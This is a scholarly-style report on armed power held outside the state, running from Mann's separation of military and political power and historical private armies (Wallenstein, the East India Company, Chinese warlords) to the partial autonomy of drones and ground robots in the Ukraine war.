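# Armed power outside the state when machines replace soldiers

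## Why Mann separated military power from political power

Armed power outside the state is organised violence controlled by people who do not govern. Warlords, mercenary companies, militias, insurgents and cartels have all held it, and so have generals whose troops would follow them against the government that paid their wages. This was common for much of history. Modern states absorbed or suppressed much of it, partly because an army needed thousands of people and few other organisations could keep recruiting, feeding, paying and disciplining that many. Drones, ground robots and other machines now do some of the work that soldiers did. A person steers some of them throughout (remotely piloted systems), while others perform part or all of a task, such as navigation or the final approach to a target, on their own (autonomous systems). If such machines take over enough of the work, a company,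 a militia or a faction within a state might hold serious coercive power without first recruiting an army.

Sociologists have long asked whether military power is separate from government or one of its tools. The best-known case for separating the two comes from Michael Mann, a British-American sociologist who spent about three decades on *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history of power from prehistory to the present. Mann treats power as the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the need for shared meaning, norms and ritual, and is wielded by churches and nationalist movements. Economic power comes from the need to extract, make, distribute and consume things, and is held by classes and corporations. Each source consists of real organisations with their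 own geographical reach. Domhoff points out in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that one kind of power can turn into another, since an army can seize a government and money can buy one. None of the four is always dominant, and Mann told Jerónimo (2013), in *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology*, that by the last two volumes he had given up hope of ranking them by their overall causal weight.

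The German sociologist Max Weber, on whom Mann draws heavily, used only three types of power. Mann told Adereth (2022), in *Power, States, and Wars*, that his involvement in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British movement against nuclear weapons, persuaded him to add military power as a fourth. Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, a 2006 collection of essays on Mann's work, calls this the most distinctive part of the model and describes the separation of military from political power as contentious.

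Mann's wording changed over the years, but in the later volumes he defines military power as "the social organization of concentrated and lethal violence" and political power as the centralised, territorial regulation of social life. On these definitions, a warlord's band and a national army both have military power, whoever owns them. Only a body that makes rules from a centre for everyone inside a boundary has political power, and for Mann that means a state. Because Mann's definition of military power requires social organization, a warehouse full of armed drones becomes military power only when some group of people can supply the drones, direct them and agree on what they are for.

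### Weber's monopoly of force

In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Most people still start from this definition, and anyone who does will see a private army as an anomaly: a leftover from earlier times, a body acting under the state's licence, or a sign that the state is failing.

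In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) breaks Weber's conception of the state into its elements. A state has specialised institutions and staff, and political relations radiate outwards from its centre. It covers a demarcated territory, where it has a monopoly on making binding rules, backed by a monopoly on the means of physical violence. Mann accepts all of this except the final phrase about violence, which he thinks comes close to equating the state with military force.

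Mann's reasons were historical, and Domhoff lists those given in the first volume of *The Sources*. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most states in history did not control all the armed forces on the territory they claimed to regulate. Some armies set out on conquests that their home state did not control. Even an army that officially answers to the state usually remains separate from the state's other institutions, which is why soldiers can overthrow politicians. In Europe around 1500, for example, Mann estimates that state functions almost certainly took less than one per cent of national wealth, and a king went to war with the help of loyal barons who had their own men.

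This criticism of Weber is a little unfair. He was describing the modern state, and he said in the same lecture that all sorts of associations had normally used force in earlier times. He also defined the state's monopoly as a successful claim to *legitimate* force, a word Mann's paraphrase leaves out, so the existence of an armed cartel does not refute him. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly set an even weaker condition, requiring only that a state's officials "more or less successfully claim control" over the chief concentrated means of violence in a large territory.

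A narrower version of Mann's objection survives, and it is enough for the subject of private force. Some states achieved control over violence, to varying degrees, in some periods. A scholar who makes that control part of the definition of a state will find it awkward to ask how a state could lose it. Achieving control also did not make soldiers and rulers into one body. In *A theory of the modern state*, a chapter from the second volume of *The Sources*, Mann (2013) concedes that modern states formally monopolise the means of military violence, but adds that military organisation kept its autonomy and exercised it through bodies that were formally the state's. His account therefore allows for armed power held by a faction, such as a palace guard or a general's own troops, as well as by outsiders.

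### The argument of the 1984 article

Mann wrote the article to explain why states have any power of their own, when every technique they use is also available to others. His answer was geography, because only a state is centralised over a bounded territory, with authority that runs throughout it and stops at its borders. He therefore had to show that other powerful organisations have a different shape. This was easy for corporations. General Motors, he remarks, rules the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of its employees, but not the territory around Detroit. Religions spread through communication networks and pay little attention to borders. Armies were harder because modern states own nearly all of them, and Mann says he lacks the space for a full justification. He makes two points about armies, and a third argument, about techniques of power in general, appears earlier in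 the article.

Mann begins with organisation, arguing that some warfare works best without a territorial centre. He says that guerrillas, military feudalism (lords who bring their own followers to the field) and warrior bands were all effective at many periods, but he cites no campaigns in support. He also notes, in discussing the division of labour, that armies which kept infantry, cavalry and artillery as separate, co-ordinated arms would normally defeat forces that mixed them up, at least in high-intensity warfare, and that it was usually states that organised such armies. He can therefore support only the limited claim that forces without a centre do well in raiding, ambush and local defence. They usually lose to a co-ordinated army in open battle, and anyone claiming that new weapons let a small force win would have to show that this had changed.

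Mann's point about distance has proved more useful. He argues that military power has two radii. Within the shorter one, the control radius, an armed force can direct everyday behaviour. This takes a lot of organised coercion, supplies and a local surplus, so it is practical only close to the troops and in places rich enough to support them. Such control is concentrated in pockets and along roads. It penetrates peasant agriculture poorly, because the population is scattered and there is little to seize in any one place. Limits on supply help to explain why. According to Domhoff, until very recently an army could carry only enough food to march 50 or 60 miles, and beyond that it had to feed itself from the countryside.

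The longer distance is the striking radius. Within it, the force makes only broad demands, such as paying tribute, performing acts of submission and refraining from revolt, without trying to run people's lives. People comply because they fear a punitive expedition. Mann credits the historian Owen Lattimore with showing that this radius has normally been far greater than the reach of political control.

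Mann's modern example is Britain's expedition to the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain could defeat the Argentine regime, discredit it, and do the same again if necessary, but Mann thought it incapable of providing a political future for the islands. That example has aged badly, since the islands stayed under British administration for decades afterwards. He offered a better one in 2022, when he told Adereth that the United States had been able to destroy Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq but not to impose a client government there. If the strongest army in the world can destroy a regime but fail to replace it, a militia or a company should expect the same difficulty. Drones lengthen the striking radius of whoever flies them. But the control radius is short because of supply, surplus and the need for armed people to be constantly present among those they control, and a longer-ranged weapon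 does not obviously change any of these.

Mann's remaining argument is that no technique of power belongs only to states. They use military, economic and ideological means, as everyone else does, and a technique that may begin inside the state does not stay there. His example is literacy, which in Mesopotamia developed within the state. Scribes at the temple storehouses of the city-states used picture-signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. The later syllabic script, cuneiform, remained largely inside the bureaucracy and helped to hold the first empires together. Simpler alphabetic scripts and parchment appeared around the beginning of the first millennium BC. By then the pioneers were peasant traders, village priests and loosely federated trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks. Writing had supported the despotic empires, but it now undermined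 them as the power of these groups came to rival theirs.

States also adopt techniques from the society around them. The Soviet state took over methods of communication, surveillance and accounting much like those that capitalist firms had pioneered. Mann concludes that virtually no technique in the history of the infrastructure of power necessarily belongs to either the state or society.

The argument implies that a military technique will not necessarily stay with states just because they paid for its invention. It does not show that armed drones will spread to everybody and weaken states. Nor is it a reliable guide to how fast a technique will spread. Literacy, which Mann calls slow-paced, took something like two thousand years to get from the first scribes to the traders who used the alphabet. The argument also leaves open who gains. Mann says that improvements of this kind do not necessarily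 change the relation between a state and its society, because both sides usually end up with them. A militia that acquires drones will often face an army that has acquired more of them.

### Poggi's objection and Mann's reply

Gianfranco Poggi, an Italian sociologist of the state, thought Mann was wrong to count military power as a fourth source of power. In his chapter for *An Anatomy of Power*, subtitled as a defence of the "Holy Trinity" against Mann's military attack, he recognises only economic, ideological and political power. Each rests on control of a particular resource. For political power that resource is violence, which makes military power a specialised form of political power. The objection has force because, without organised violence, it is hard to say what distinguishes a government's commands from advice. Poggi knew that armies can turn on governments, and his book *Forms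 of Power* (2001) ends with a chapter on the military elite's tendency to use organised coercion for its own purposes. He regards this as a conflict within political power, between two groups with a claim on the same resource.

In *The sources of social power revisited* (2006), his reply in the same volume, Mann keeps all four sources. He argues that they are "embodied in real networks of people", which gives them some causal autonomy, and that their boundaries rarely coincide. On this view, the fact that ministers and generals both ultimately depend on violence matters less than whether the people who do the killing and the people who make the rules belong to one organisation with one territorial reach. The two radii are a reason to think that they often do not.

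Mann later moved the definitions further apart. He told Jerónimo that political power is backed by coercion that is mostly non-lethal, routine and bound by rules. Military power is lethal violence meant to terrify, kill and wound, with few rules or none. Mann thus partly agrees with Poggi. Government does rest on force, in the form of fines, arrests and evictions, but these differ in kind from a bombardment.

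Mann's sharper wording drew new objections. *The rule of war*, a geographer's comment on the interview published on Geographical Imaginations, objects that modern armies are among the most bureaucratic and lawyer-ridden organisations there are, and that even irregular fighters follow codes, though fluid ones. It also objects that Mann's new definitions leave out conflicts inside states and across their borders, which is where militias and cartels operate. *Nationalism and military power in the twentieth century and beyond* (2016), a chapter in a later volume on Mann, goes further and argues that such a strict separation leads into "explanatory blind alleys". It proposes tracing the long growth of bureaucratic coercion instead, and predicts that coercive power will expand as the dominant social organisations do.

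These criticisms weaken the 2013 wording more than the idea behind it. It would be odd to say that a security company lacks military power because it has contracts, ranks, a payroll and well-kept files. The definition in the later volumes, organised and concentrated lethal violence, avoids this problem and is the better one to use. Part of the disagreement with Poggi is about how to use a word, which evidence can't settle.

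The choice between Poggi's view and Mann's still affects how we understand private armies. If Poggi is right, a company or militia that builds up serious force has already acquired political power, and is best thought of as a rival government or a detached part of an existing one. If Mann is right, it may strike, extort and protect for years without governing anybody, so its long-range strikes don't show whether it can rule.

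Mann also allows that a group without political power can acquire it, but only by changing how it is organised. He writes that feudal manors which administered justice and raised military levies under a weak king had become "mini-states". Stateless peoples who conquered societies with states either built a state themselves or caused the conquered society to regress. Powerful groups of the present, among which he counts General Motors, the Catholic Church and the US military, can monitor states they have propped up, but they could not do those states' jobs without changing their own structure. If the same argument applies to a company with an army of machines, the company can rule a population only by ceasing to be organised like a company, a claim that evidence could support or refute. This report prefers Mann's separation mainly because it leaves that question to evidence, whereas Poggi's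 definition partly settles it in advance.

### Three levels of coercive power

If force and government can exist separately, owning weapons is a poor measure of either. Better measures of serious coercive power are whether an organisation can use its weapons to hurt an opponent, whether it can hold ground against a state, and whether it can govern the people who live there.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the classic account of hurting, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. The power to hurt is bargaining power, and it works only if the victim can avoid the pain by giving in. An organisation has this power when it can inflict losses that an opponent must take into account, and can do so again after the opponent has adapted, so one spectacular attack is not enough. The only geographical requirement at this level is Mann's striking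 radius, since the attacker may live far away and never occupy territory.

Holding ground belongs to what Schelling calls brute force, because it means keeping what others are trying to take. An armed group has shown that it can hold a place only if a state has seriously tried to recover it and failed, or has judged that trying would require too many lives or resources. Control of remote territory that no government has bothered to enter is weak evidence. Many armed groups also have a state sponsor that supplies weapons, money or shelter, and if the sponsor's own forces protect the territory, the sponsor is holding it rather than the group.

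Governing means exercising Mann's political power, even on a small scale. The organisation makes rules for everyone in an area, collects regular payments and settles disputes, and people mostly comply even when no armed man is in sight. Infrastructural power is Mann's term for a state's capacity to reach into a society and carry out decisions there. A modern state has enormous infrastructural power. It can tax incomes at source and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory. A militia could govern a valley with far less, but not by force alone. Force alone will soon "deflate", in a phrase Mann takes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, so some rules have to become habits that people take for granted.

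Each level is normally harder to reach than the one before, but an organisation can skip one. For example, a gang may collect taxes and keep order in a neighbourhood the police have abandoned without having fought an army for it. Its rule may last only until the state decides to come back.

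## How private armies were raised, paid and brought under states

Few governments before the eighteenth century recruited, equipped and fed their armies entirely through their own officials. David Parrott, in *The Business of War* (2012), calls the wholly state-run army an anomaly in European history and dates the deliberate effort to create one to roughly 1760–1960. Earlier rulers bought troops, weapons and food from contractors, and Western governments have since gone back to buying much of their military support this way. Most contractors had little power of their own, but some private armies grew big enough to frighten or replace the governments they served. Examples include the armies of Albrecht von Wallenstein in the 1620s and 1630s, the English East India Company and the Chinese warlords.

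### Wallenstein's army on credit

The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) began with a revolt in Bohemia against Habsburg rule and spread across the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and central European territories under a Habsburg emperor. The historian Peter Wilson writes in *War and Peace as Profit* (2025) that the Empire had no more than a few thousand soldiers under arms just before the war, 70,000 within a few years, and at least 140,000 after 1625. By then Denmark had joined the war, and Emperor Ferdinand II had let Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who had grown rich on confiscated rebel estates, raise an army for him. Ferdinand could not afford the army, but Wallenstein offered to find most of the money by borrowing and by getting his officers to do the same.

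Herbert Langer's *Army Finances, Production and Commerce* describes how rulers delegated recruiting. A ruler issued a permit to an experienced officer, preferably a rich one, who usually became colonel of the regiment he raised. The colonel gave permits to junior officers, who hired men in markets, streets and inns with a small cash payment. Most soldiers joined voluntarily. An infantryman earned about four thalers a month, barely more than a poverty wage, and his commander deducted the price of his equipment from it. A musket cost about a month's pay.

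Italian mercenary captains of the fifteenth century expected a short war and demanded a large payment in advance. From the later sixteenth century, wars lasted for years. Parrott (2013) explains in *¿Revolución militar o devolución militar?* that colonels then began to treat a regiment as an investment, paying to recruit and equip it and hoping to earn the money back over five or ten years. Many had borrowed from numerous lenders, some of whom never went near the army.

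Private men could often borrow on better terms than a ruler, and sometimes when nobody would lend to the ruler at all. In the winter of 1631–32, the general Gottfried Heinrich von Pappenheim estimated that he needed 300,000 thalers for an army to distract the Swedes, but neither the emperor nor the elector of Bavaria would provide it. He stripped local garrisons and persuaded colonels to advance some capital, according to *The military contractor at war*, a chapter of Parrott's book. With 4,000 to 5,000 men, he drew off a Swedish force of 10,000 that was blockading Magdeburg and entered the city.

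Credit only postponed the cost of an army, which was very large. Langer puts the wartime cost of an infantry regiment of about 3,000 men at 400,000 to 450,000 florins a year, so ten regiments would have cost at least four million a year. Louis de Geer, an arms manufacturer with one of the largest fortunes in Wilson's account, left 1.7 million, which would have paid for those ten regiments for less than six months.

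The money therefore had to come from the population. In the colder months soldiers lodged in private houses, and the householders fed and heated them. Commanders also demanded "contributions", large sums due so soon that towns often had to borrow them. People credited Wallenstein with inventing the method, but other generals used it too. In November 1627 Wallenstein's field marshal forced an agreement on the duke of Pomerania, who had to take in eight regiments, about 24,000 men. The soldiers were supposed to leave trade and production alone, keep to set routes and accept the food on offer. These terms protected the army's income as well as the civilians, since a ruined district could pay nothing the following year. The soldiers often ignored them, and after they left, the duke described his duchy's three years of suffering in a tract.

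This way of raising money worked only where soldiers were in the house or at the town gate, within what Mann calls the control radius. An army that occupied more land had more people to charge, and Parrott points out that it could also get further credit more easily.

In 1625 Wallenstein bought complete equipment for seven regiments, about 15,000 men, from the gunsmiths of Suhl in Thuringia, who sold to both Protestant and Catholic armies. He then turned his own duchy of Friedland, in northern Bohemia, into a supply base. Its workshops produced bread, clothing, boots, tools and firearms, which were carried to the army on the river Elbe. Few other generals governed a territory that they could organise around the needs of their troops.

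Wallenstein probably wanted more than profit, although Singer (2003), in *The Ultimate Military Entrepreneur*, presents profit as his only aim. Most people in the business made poor profits, and Wilson concludes that the Thirty Years' War made more losers than winners. He finds a good number of imperial generals who owned at least 100,000 florins, but by his rough estimate 7.2 million men served in the war's armies and only about 1,500 held a colonel's rank. An imperial colonel's official pay also fell from 500 florins a month in 1625 to 125 in 1634.

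Some of the most ambitious commanders wanted land and rank more than cash. Bernhard of Weimar, who fought for Sweden and later for France, died with a million livres invested abroad, but throughout his career he wanted his own principality. Emperor Ferdinand II, who could not repay what he owed Wallenstein, made him duke of Mecklenburg as well as of Friedland.

In 1630 the German princes, who hated the contributions and feared Wallenstein's power, pressed Emperor Ferdinand into dismissing him. Wallenstein's banker, Hans de Witte, who had lent against contributions that would never arrive, killed himself. Swedish victories soon forced the emperor to take Wallenstein back, and Parrott notes that the same colonels offered to rebuild the regiments they had just disbanded.

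Wallenstein's second break with Emperor Ferdinand led to his death. At the start of 1634 the court in Vienna ordered the army out of its winter quarters on Habsburg land. According to *From military enterprise to standing armies* (2010), forty-seven senior officers, each the owner of at least one regiment, met at Pilsen, dismissed the order as impractical, and signed an oath of unconditional obedience to Wallenstein. He then had about 45,000 effective troops, compared with more than 100,000 on paper in 1629. Ferdinand treated the oath as treason, secretly removed Wallenstein from command, and told trusted generals to take him dead or alive. Within weeks most of the army had gone over to the emperor, and on 25 February a group of Wallenstein's own officers killed him at Eger, near the Bohemian border. Ferdinand divided Wallenstein's estates among those who had stayed loyal.

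The colonels had financial reasons to desert Wallenstein. They could recover their investments only if a ruler kept authorising contributions and a peace treaty recognised the debts owed to them. Wallenstein could promise neither unless he became a sovereign himself. His army could hurt the emperor's enemies and hold ground against them, but outside his own duchies it raised money under the emperor's authority, which the emperor could withdraw.

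### The East India Company and the taxes of Bengal

The East India Company acquired a far more secure income. London merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter that gave them a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For most of its first 150 years it kept only modest garrisons to protect its trading posts. In the 1740s and 1750s, during wars with its French rival, it began hiring large numbers of Indian infantry, called sepoys, and drilling them in European style under British officers. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, most of them sepoys, against the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey. He won largely because he had conspired with one of the nawab's commanders and with leading bankers.

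After a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This was the right to collect the provinces' revenue in return for a fixed annual tribute. The Company had previously paid for soldiers out of trade, loans and whatever it could extract from Indian allies. From 1765, when the grant took effect, Indian taxpayers, mostly peasants, supported its army through the land tax.

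The East India Company hired soldiers from northern India's large market for military labour. Its Bengal Army recruited heavily among peasant families in Awadh and Bihar, whose sons had long served various rulers, and attracted them with regular pay and later pensions. Many of the Company's muskets came from British gunmakers. When Britain went to war with France in 1793 and ran short of weapons, the government took over muskets made for the Company and adopted their simpler pattern for its own troops.

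The economic historian Frederic Lane, whose model Tilly summarises, calls the profit on a monopoly of force "tribute". If a ruler spends 50 on keeping enemies out and subjects in order, and collects 75 in taxes, the tribute is 25. In Bengal the tribute went to a trading firm, the Company, which spent surplus revenue on Indian goods for export. It had previously bought these goods largely with silver shipped from Europe. Shareholders pushed for higher dividends, employees made private fortunes, and from 1767 the British government demanded £400,000 a year.

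The surplus proved unreliable. Famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769–70 while military spending kept rising, and in 1772 the Company had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament attached conditions, passing a first regulating law in 1773, and in 1784 it set up a Board of Control in London to supervise the Company's civil and military government. Ministers were taking control of the Company's policy while its army was still growing.

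The Company's army was much larger than Britain's peacetime army, but the gap had mostly closed by 1805. The usual figures for the Company's three regional armies are about 18,000 men in 1763, 115,000 in 1782 and 154,000 in 1805, though some counts for the early 1800s come closer to 200,000. Britain had only about 40,000 regular soldiers when war with France began in 1793, and more than 250,000 at the wartime peak in 1813. Popular histories often say the Company's army was twice the size of Britain's in about 1800, but that is doubtful for 1805.

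The Company's rule ended because part of this army rebelled against it. In May 1857 sepoys mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Most regiments of the Bengal Army joined them or had to surrender their weapons, and a wider rebellion spread across northern India. The armies of Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, but the Company still needed the British state's help to keep its territory. British regiments and newly raised troops from the Punjab did much of the fighting, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

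The East India Company's history fits Mann's claim that a company can govern a population only by ceasing to be organised like a company. After 1765 it acquired tax collectors, courts and a civil service. In 1833 Parliament ended what remained of its trade and guaranteed its shareholders a fixed dividend out of Indian revenue, so they owned little more than a claim on a government's taxes. But the change took nearly seventy years, and the Company both traded and governed for much of that time, so a firm with an army can stay a firm for longer than Mann's argument might suggest.

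### China's generals after 1916

The Chinese warlords began as factions inside a state. In its last years the Qing dynasty built a modern force, the Beiyang Army, under Yuan Shikai, and many of the army's senior officers owed their careers to him. Yuan became president of the new republic in 1912. When he died in June 1916, nobody else could make all of his generals obey, and they kept their troops and the provinces where those troops were stationed. A national government survived in Beijing, and generals fought to control it, partly because whoever held the capital had foreign recognition, the surplus from the foreign-run customs service and a better chance of raising loans.

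Giustozzi (2005), in *The debate on warlordism*, reports the view of Dick Whittaker, a historian of the ancient world who compared China with the late Roman Empire. Whittaker traced the Chinese warlord armies to the breakup of the national army into its generals' personal armies and to the militias raised by the gentry, the landowning families who dominated local affairs. These two kinds of force began to merge. A general needed the gentry and the local bureaucrats connected with them to extract a surplus from the countryside and secure his hold on the land, which also supplied his recruits. Whittaker thought the warlords had no radical aims because they could hardly attack the landowners who helped them collect their income.

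Warlords in China found recruits easily. Most soldiers joined because they were poor and an army offered food and at least the promise of wages, although Giustozzi lists forced recruitment among the usual marks of a warlord. Estimates of the number of soldiers rise from about half a million in 1916 to perhaps two million in 1928. Provincial taxes paid for many of them. Generals added surcharges to the land tax and collected it years in advance, in parts of Sichuan decades in advance, and they also taxed opium and goods in transit. Some took over arsenals built by the old government, and others imported weapons despite an embargo that the main foreign powers had agreed in 1919. Giustozzi also names Japan and the Soviet Union among the warlords' funders.

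It is hard to say how much of this money a typical warlord kept. Some became very rich, and some scholars argue that more recent warlords fight mainly out of greed. Giustozzi doubts this, because a commander has to redistribute a great deal to keep an army together and is likely to unsettle his men if he takes too much for himself. The same taxes could also support a real government. Yan Xishan, who held Shanxi province with interruptions from 1911 to 1949, built roads, schools and factories there, so he almost certainly had political power in Mann's sense.

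The warlord period conventionally ends in 1928, although many of the warlords' armies survived it. In 1926 the Nationalist Party set out from Guangdong, in the far south, with a new army that Soviet advisers had helped train. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, defeated some warlords and bargained with others, who accepted Nationalist titles and kept their troops. Japanese officers killed Zhang Zuolin, the ruler of Manchuria, in June 1928, and in December his son recognised Chiang's government. That government had brought the warlords under one flag without fully disarming them, and by 1930 several of the generals who had joined Chiang were fighting a major war against him.

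### Why private force receded

Tilly thinks national states were an unplanned result of rulers' efforts to win wars. A lord who wanted to defeat his neighbours had to extract men, food and money from the people he already controlled. To do that, he had to remove, subdue or buy off local rivals who could resist him or tax the same people. Extracting these resources produced tax offices, courts and police forces, which made the next war easier to pay for and the next rival easier to suppress.

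Tilly uses England and France as examples of rulers disarming their rivals. The Tudors broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers, demolished their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by force and loosened their hold over tenants. In France, Cardinal Richelieu and Louis XIII began to destroy the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s and condemned private armies. The policy took about another half-century to work, and great nobles still assembled armies during the Fronde, the civil wars of 1648–53. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent forces far stronger than any other armed body in their territory.

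Private rivals probably fell behind states because no private owner could raise as much money without first taking over a country. The French national debt began with a loan of 200,000 francs in 1522 and had reached about 3 billion by 1715, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. Tilly admits, however, that his essay offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better treated as a model than as proof.

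Parrott accepts that wars became larger and more expensive, but he denies that this forced states to run armies themselves, because rulers could spend the extra money on hiring troops. The French crown did so in the first half of the sixteenth century, when up to 70 per cent of the men in some of its armies were Swiss and German mercenaries. He also does not think that the Thirty Years' War discredited contracting. *Continuity, transformation and rhetoric in European warfare after 1650*, another chapter of his book, argues that states could not have fought such a long war without private credit, expertise and trading networks.

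In Parrott's account, governments took more control over policy and money after 1650 but continued to rely on private investors. Officers in many armies bought their posts, spent their own money on their units and profited from supplying them, while merchants handled food, weapons and transport. Rulers also limited how much of an army one man could own, which made it much less likely that an officer would become as powerful as Wallenstein. Bavaria was an early example, forbidding anyone to hold more than one regiment.

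States broke with military contracting during the French Revolution, when military service became a citizen's duty and profiting from it came to seem dishonourable. Parrott suggests that contracting might have continued as before if the revolutionary army had lost at Valmy in 1792. He also sees signs of growing public hostility to contractors from the 1760s, and thinks this may have mattered more than any military weakness in the system.

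Younger (2013), reviewing Parrott's book, accepts that historians have underrated contractors but doubts that this changes the larger story, because contractors fought on a ruler's behalf and the ruler's reach grew whoever owned the regiments. A contractor who depended on a state's money or permission arguably became part of that state. Younger also suspects that Parrott credits private ownership for results that came from the soldiers' experience, and points out that these supposedly efficient armies achieved little politically in three decades of fighting.

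Part of the disagreement between Tilly and Parrott disappears if we distinguish rulers' armed rivals from the contractors who supplied them with troops. Tilly mainly explains why rulers disarmed lords who could fight them. Parrott explains what happened to people who raised troops for rulers, and the evidence on them supports his account. The emperor had Wallenstein killed but kept using Wallenstein's colonels.

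Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) deals with a different problem, violence that crossed borders. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries states licensed privateers, chartered trading companies with armies and let foreign rulers recruit their subjects. They gained from the violence and could deny responsibility when convenient. Thomson argues that denying responsibility became harder. Private forces drew their home states into disputes, and other governments increasingly held states responsible for violence that started from their territory. States therefore began to ban what they had once authorised. The United States passed a neutrality law in 1794, a forerunner of modern mercenary law, and in 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering.

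Other countries could hold a state responsible for what its trading companies did. In 1623 agents of the Dutch East India Company executed ten Englishmen on the island of Ambon, in what is now Indonesia, although England and the Dutch Republic were allies. The English blamed the republic as well as the company, and the quarrel lasted until a peace treaty in 1654 provided for compensation.

Thomson's account fits the dates of the nineteenth-century bans better than Tilly's, because most European rulers had disarmed their domestic rivals well before then. It does much less to explain the case of Wallenstein, who threatened his own employer, or that of India in 1858, where Parliament was reacting to a rebellion and decades of trouble with the Company's finances. The three explanations cover different kinds of private force, and none of them has to explain every case.

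All three draw mainly on European states, which is a serious limit. Davis, in *Contemporary Challenges and Historical Reflections on the Study of Militaries, States*, complains that Tilly and Mann built their theories around conventional standing armies and gave little attention to militias, paramilitaries and other irregular forces. Tilly recognised part of the problem himself, noting that many states formed through decolonisation received weapons and training from abroad, so their rulers did not have to bargain with taxpayers for an army, and the armed forces could overshadow every other institution. Such countries may never have completed the European sequence, and private force may never have receded there as it did in Europe.

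### A revenue of one's own

Each of these armies lasted because it could draw on land or taxes. Wallenstein had contributions and a productive duchy, the Company had the land revenue of Bengal, and the Chinese generals who lasted longer had provinces. Loans could start an army but not sustain it, because lenders expected to be repaid out of somebody's taxes. A foreign sponsor could provide some of the money, as Japan and the Soviet Union did in China, but a general who depended on one could lose it whenever the sponsor changed its policy.

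To collect revenue year after year, the owners of private armies had to begin governing. They needed records, local collaborators, some restraint on their own soldiers and rules that people would follow without a fight each time. The Company and Yan Xishan developed much of this. Wallenstein did so mainly in Friedland, and the emperor destroyed him before it became clear whether he would have gone further. The revenue also made an army worth taking over, since whoever gained the territory could pay the troops. States then absorbed many of these forces and their commanders, including the emperor's colonels, the Company's regiments and those warlords who accepted a title from Chiang.

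Three large and famous cases cannot prove a rule. A fair test would also have to count the many armed bands that taxed a district for a few years and vanished. Still, the cases suggest that a private army is unlikely to survive indefinitely on fees alone, at least when it has tens of thousands of men to feed.

Modern military contractors have mostly been paid fees. In the 2012 interview *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (Cambridge University Press), Parrott said that the modern West had no equivalent of Wallenstein's arrangement with the emperor, and that even Blackwater, the American security company that worked in Iraq, did not collect taxes to pay for its operations. Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, has since sought a role in collecting Haiti's customs revenue.

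## Which of a soldier's tasks machines now perform

The private armies of earlier centuries were expensive mainly because they needed tens of thousands of men. A modern company or militia could manage with far fewer only if machines did most of the work. Soldiers watch the enemy, strike, carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, take positions, hold them, search and guard people, and keep equipment working. Machines have advanced much further in some of these tasks than in others.

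The best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies use drones and ground robots on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. Ukraine has a strong reason to replace soldiers with machines because it is short of soldiers, and it has a large defence industry and foreign help to do it with. If its army still needs people for a task, a private force probably will too, at least for now.

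### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

Remotely piloted machines depend on a radio link, a satellite link or a cable to their operator. Autonomous machines differ in how much they do alone. A partly autonomous one might only follow a route or fly the last stretch towards a target that a person has chosen. The usual definition of full autonomy in weapons comes from the US Department of Defense, which calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

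*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield. It draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Its figures stop at the end of 2024, but later accounts are similar. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the current state as "task-level autonomy". A robot manufacturer quoted in Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) estimated that at most 1 per cent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous.

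News reports often suggest more autonomy than the machines have. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and CSIS found that Ukrainians often call any unmanned machine autonomous. In October 2026, for example, a Ukrainian drone regiment announced that a ground robot had driven a 20-kilometre supply route under AI control. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* said it did so without human intervention. But NV's *В Хартии впервые испытали НРК с искусственным интеллектом в боевых условиях* reported that another robot had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and that an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. The robot was therefore partly autonomous, driving the other 93 per cent of the route itself.

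It may not have been the first such trip. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reports that another brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested AI navigation in late August, on a mission planned to last 17 hours. Tencore also claimed a world first. Its developers were still working on robots that could drive without an operator, a communications link or GPS.

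### Watching

Aerial drones now do most battlefield surveillance. They supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and industry experts. Almost every Ukrainian combat unit can see live drone video.

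Some of the observer's work is also becoming automatic. One Ukrainian company sells a module that lets a small drone fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only turns the camera, so one pilot can run several drones. The company's chief executive said in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. Software also sorts sound recordings and intercepted messages, and CSIS thinks AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in this work.

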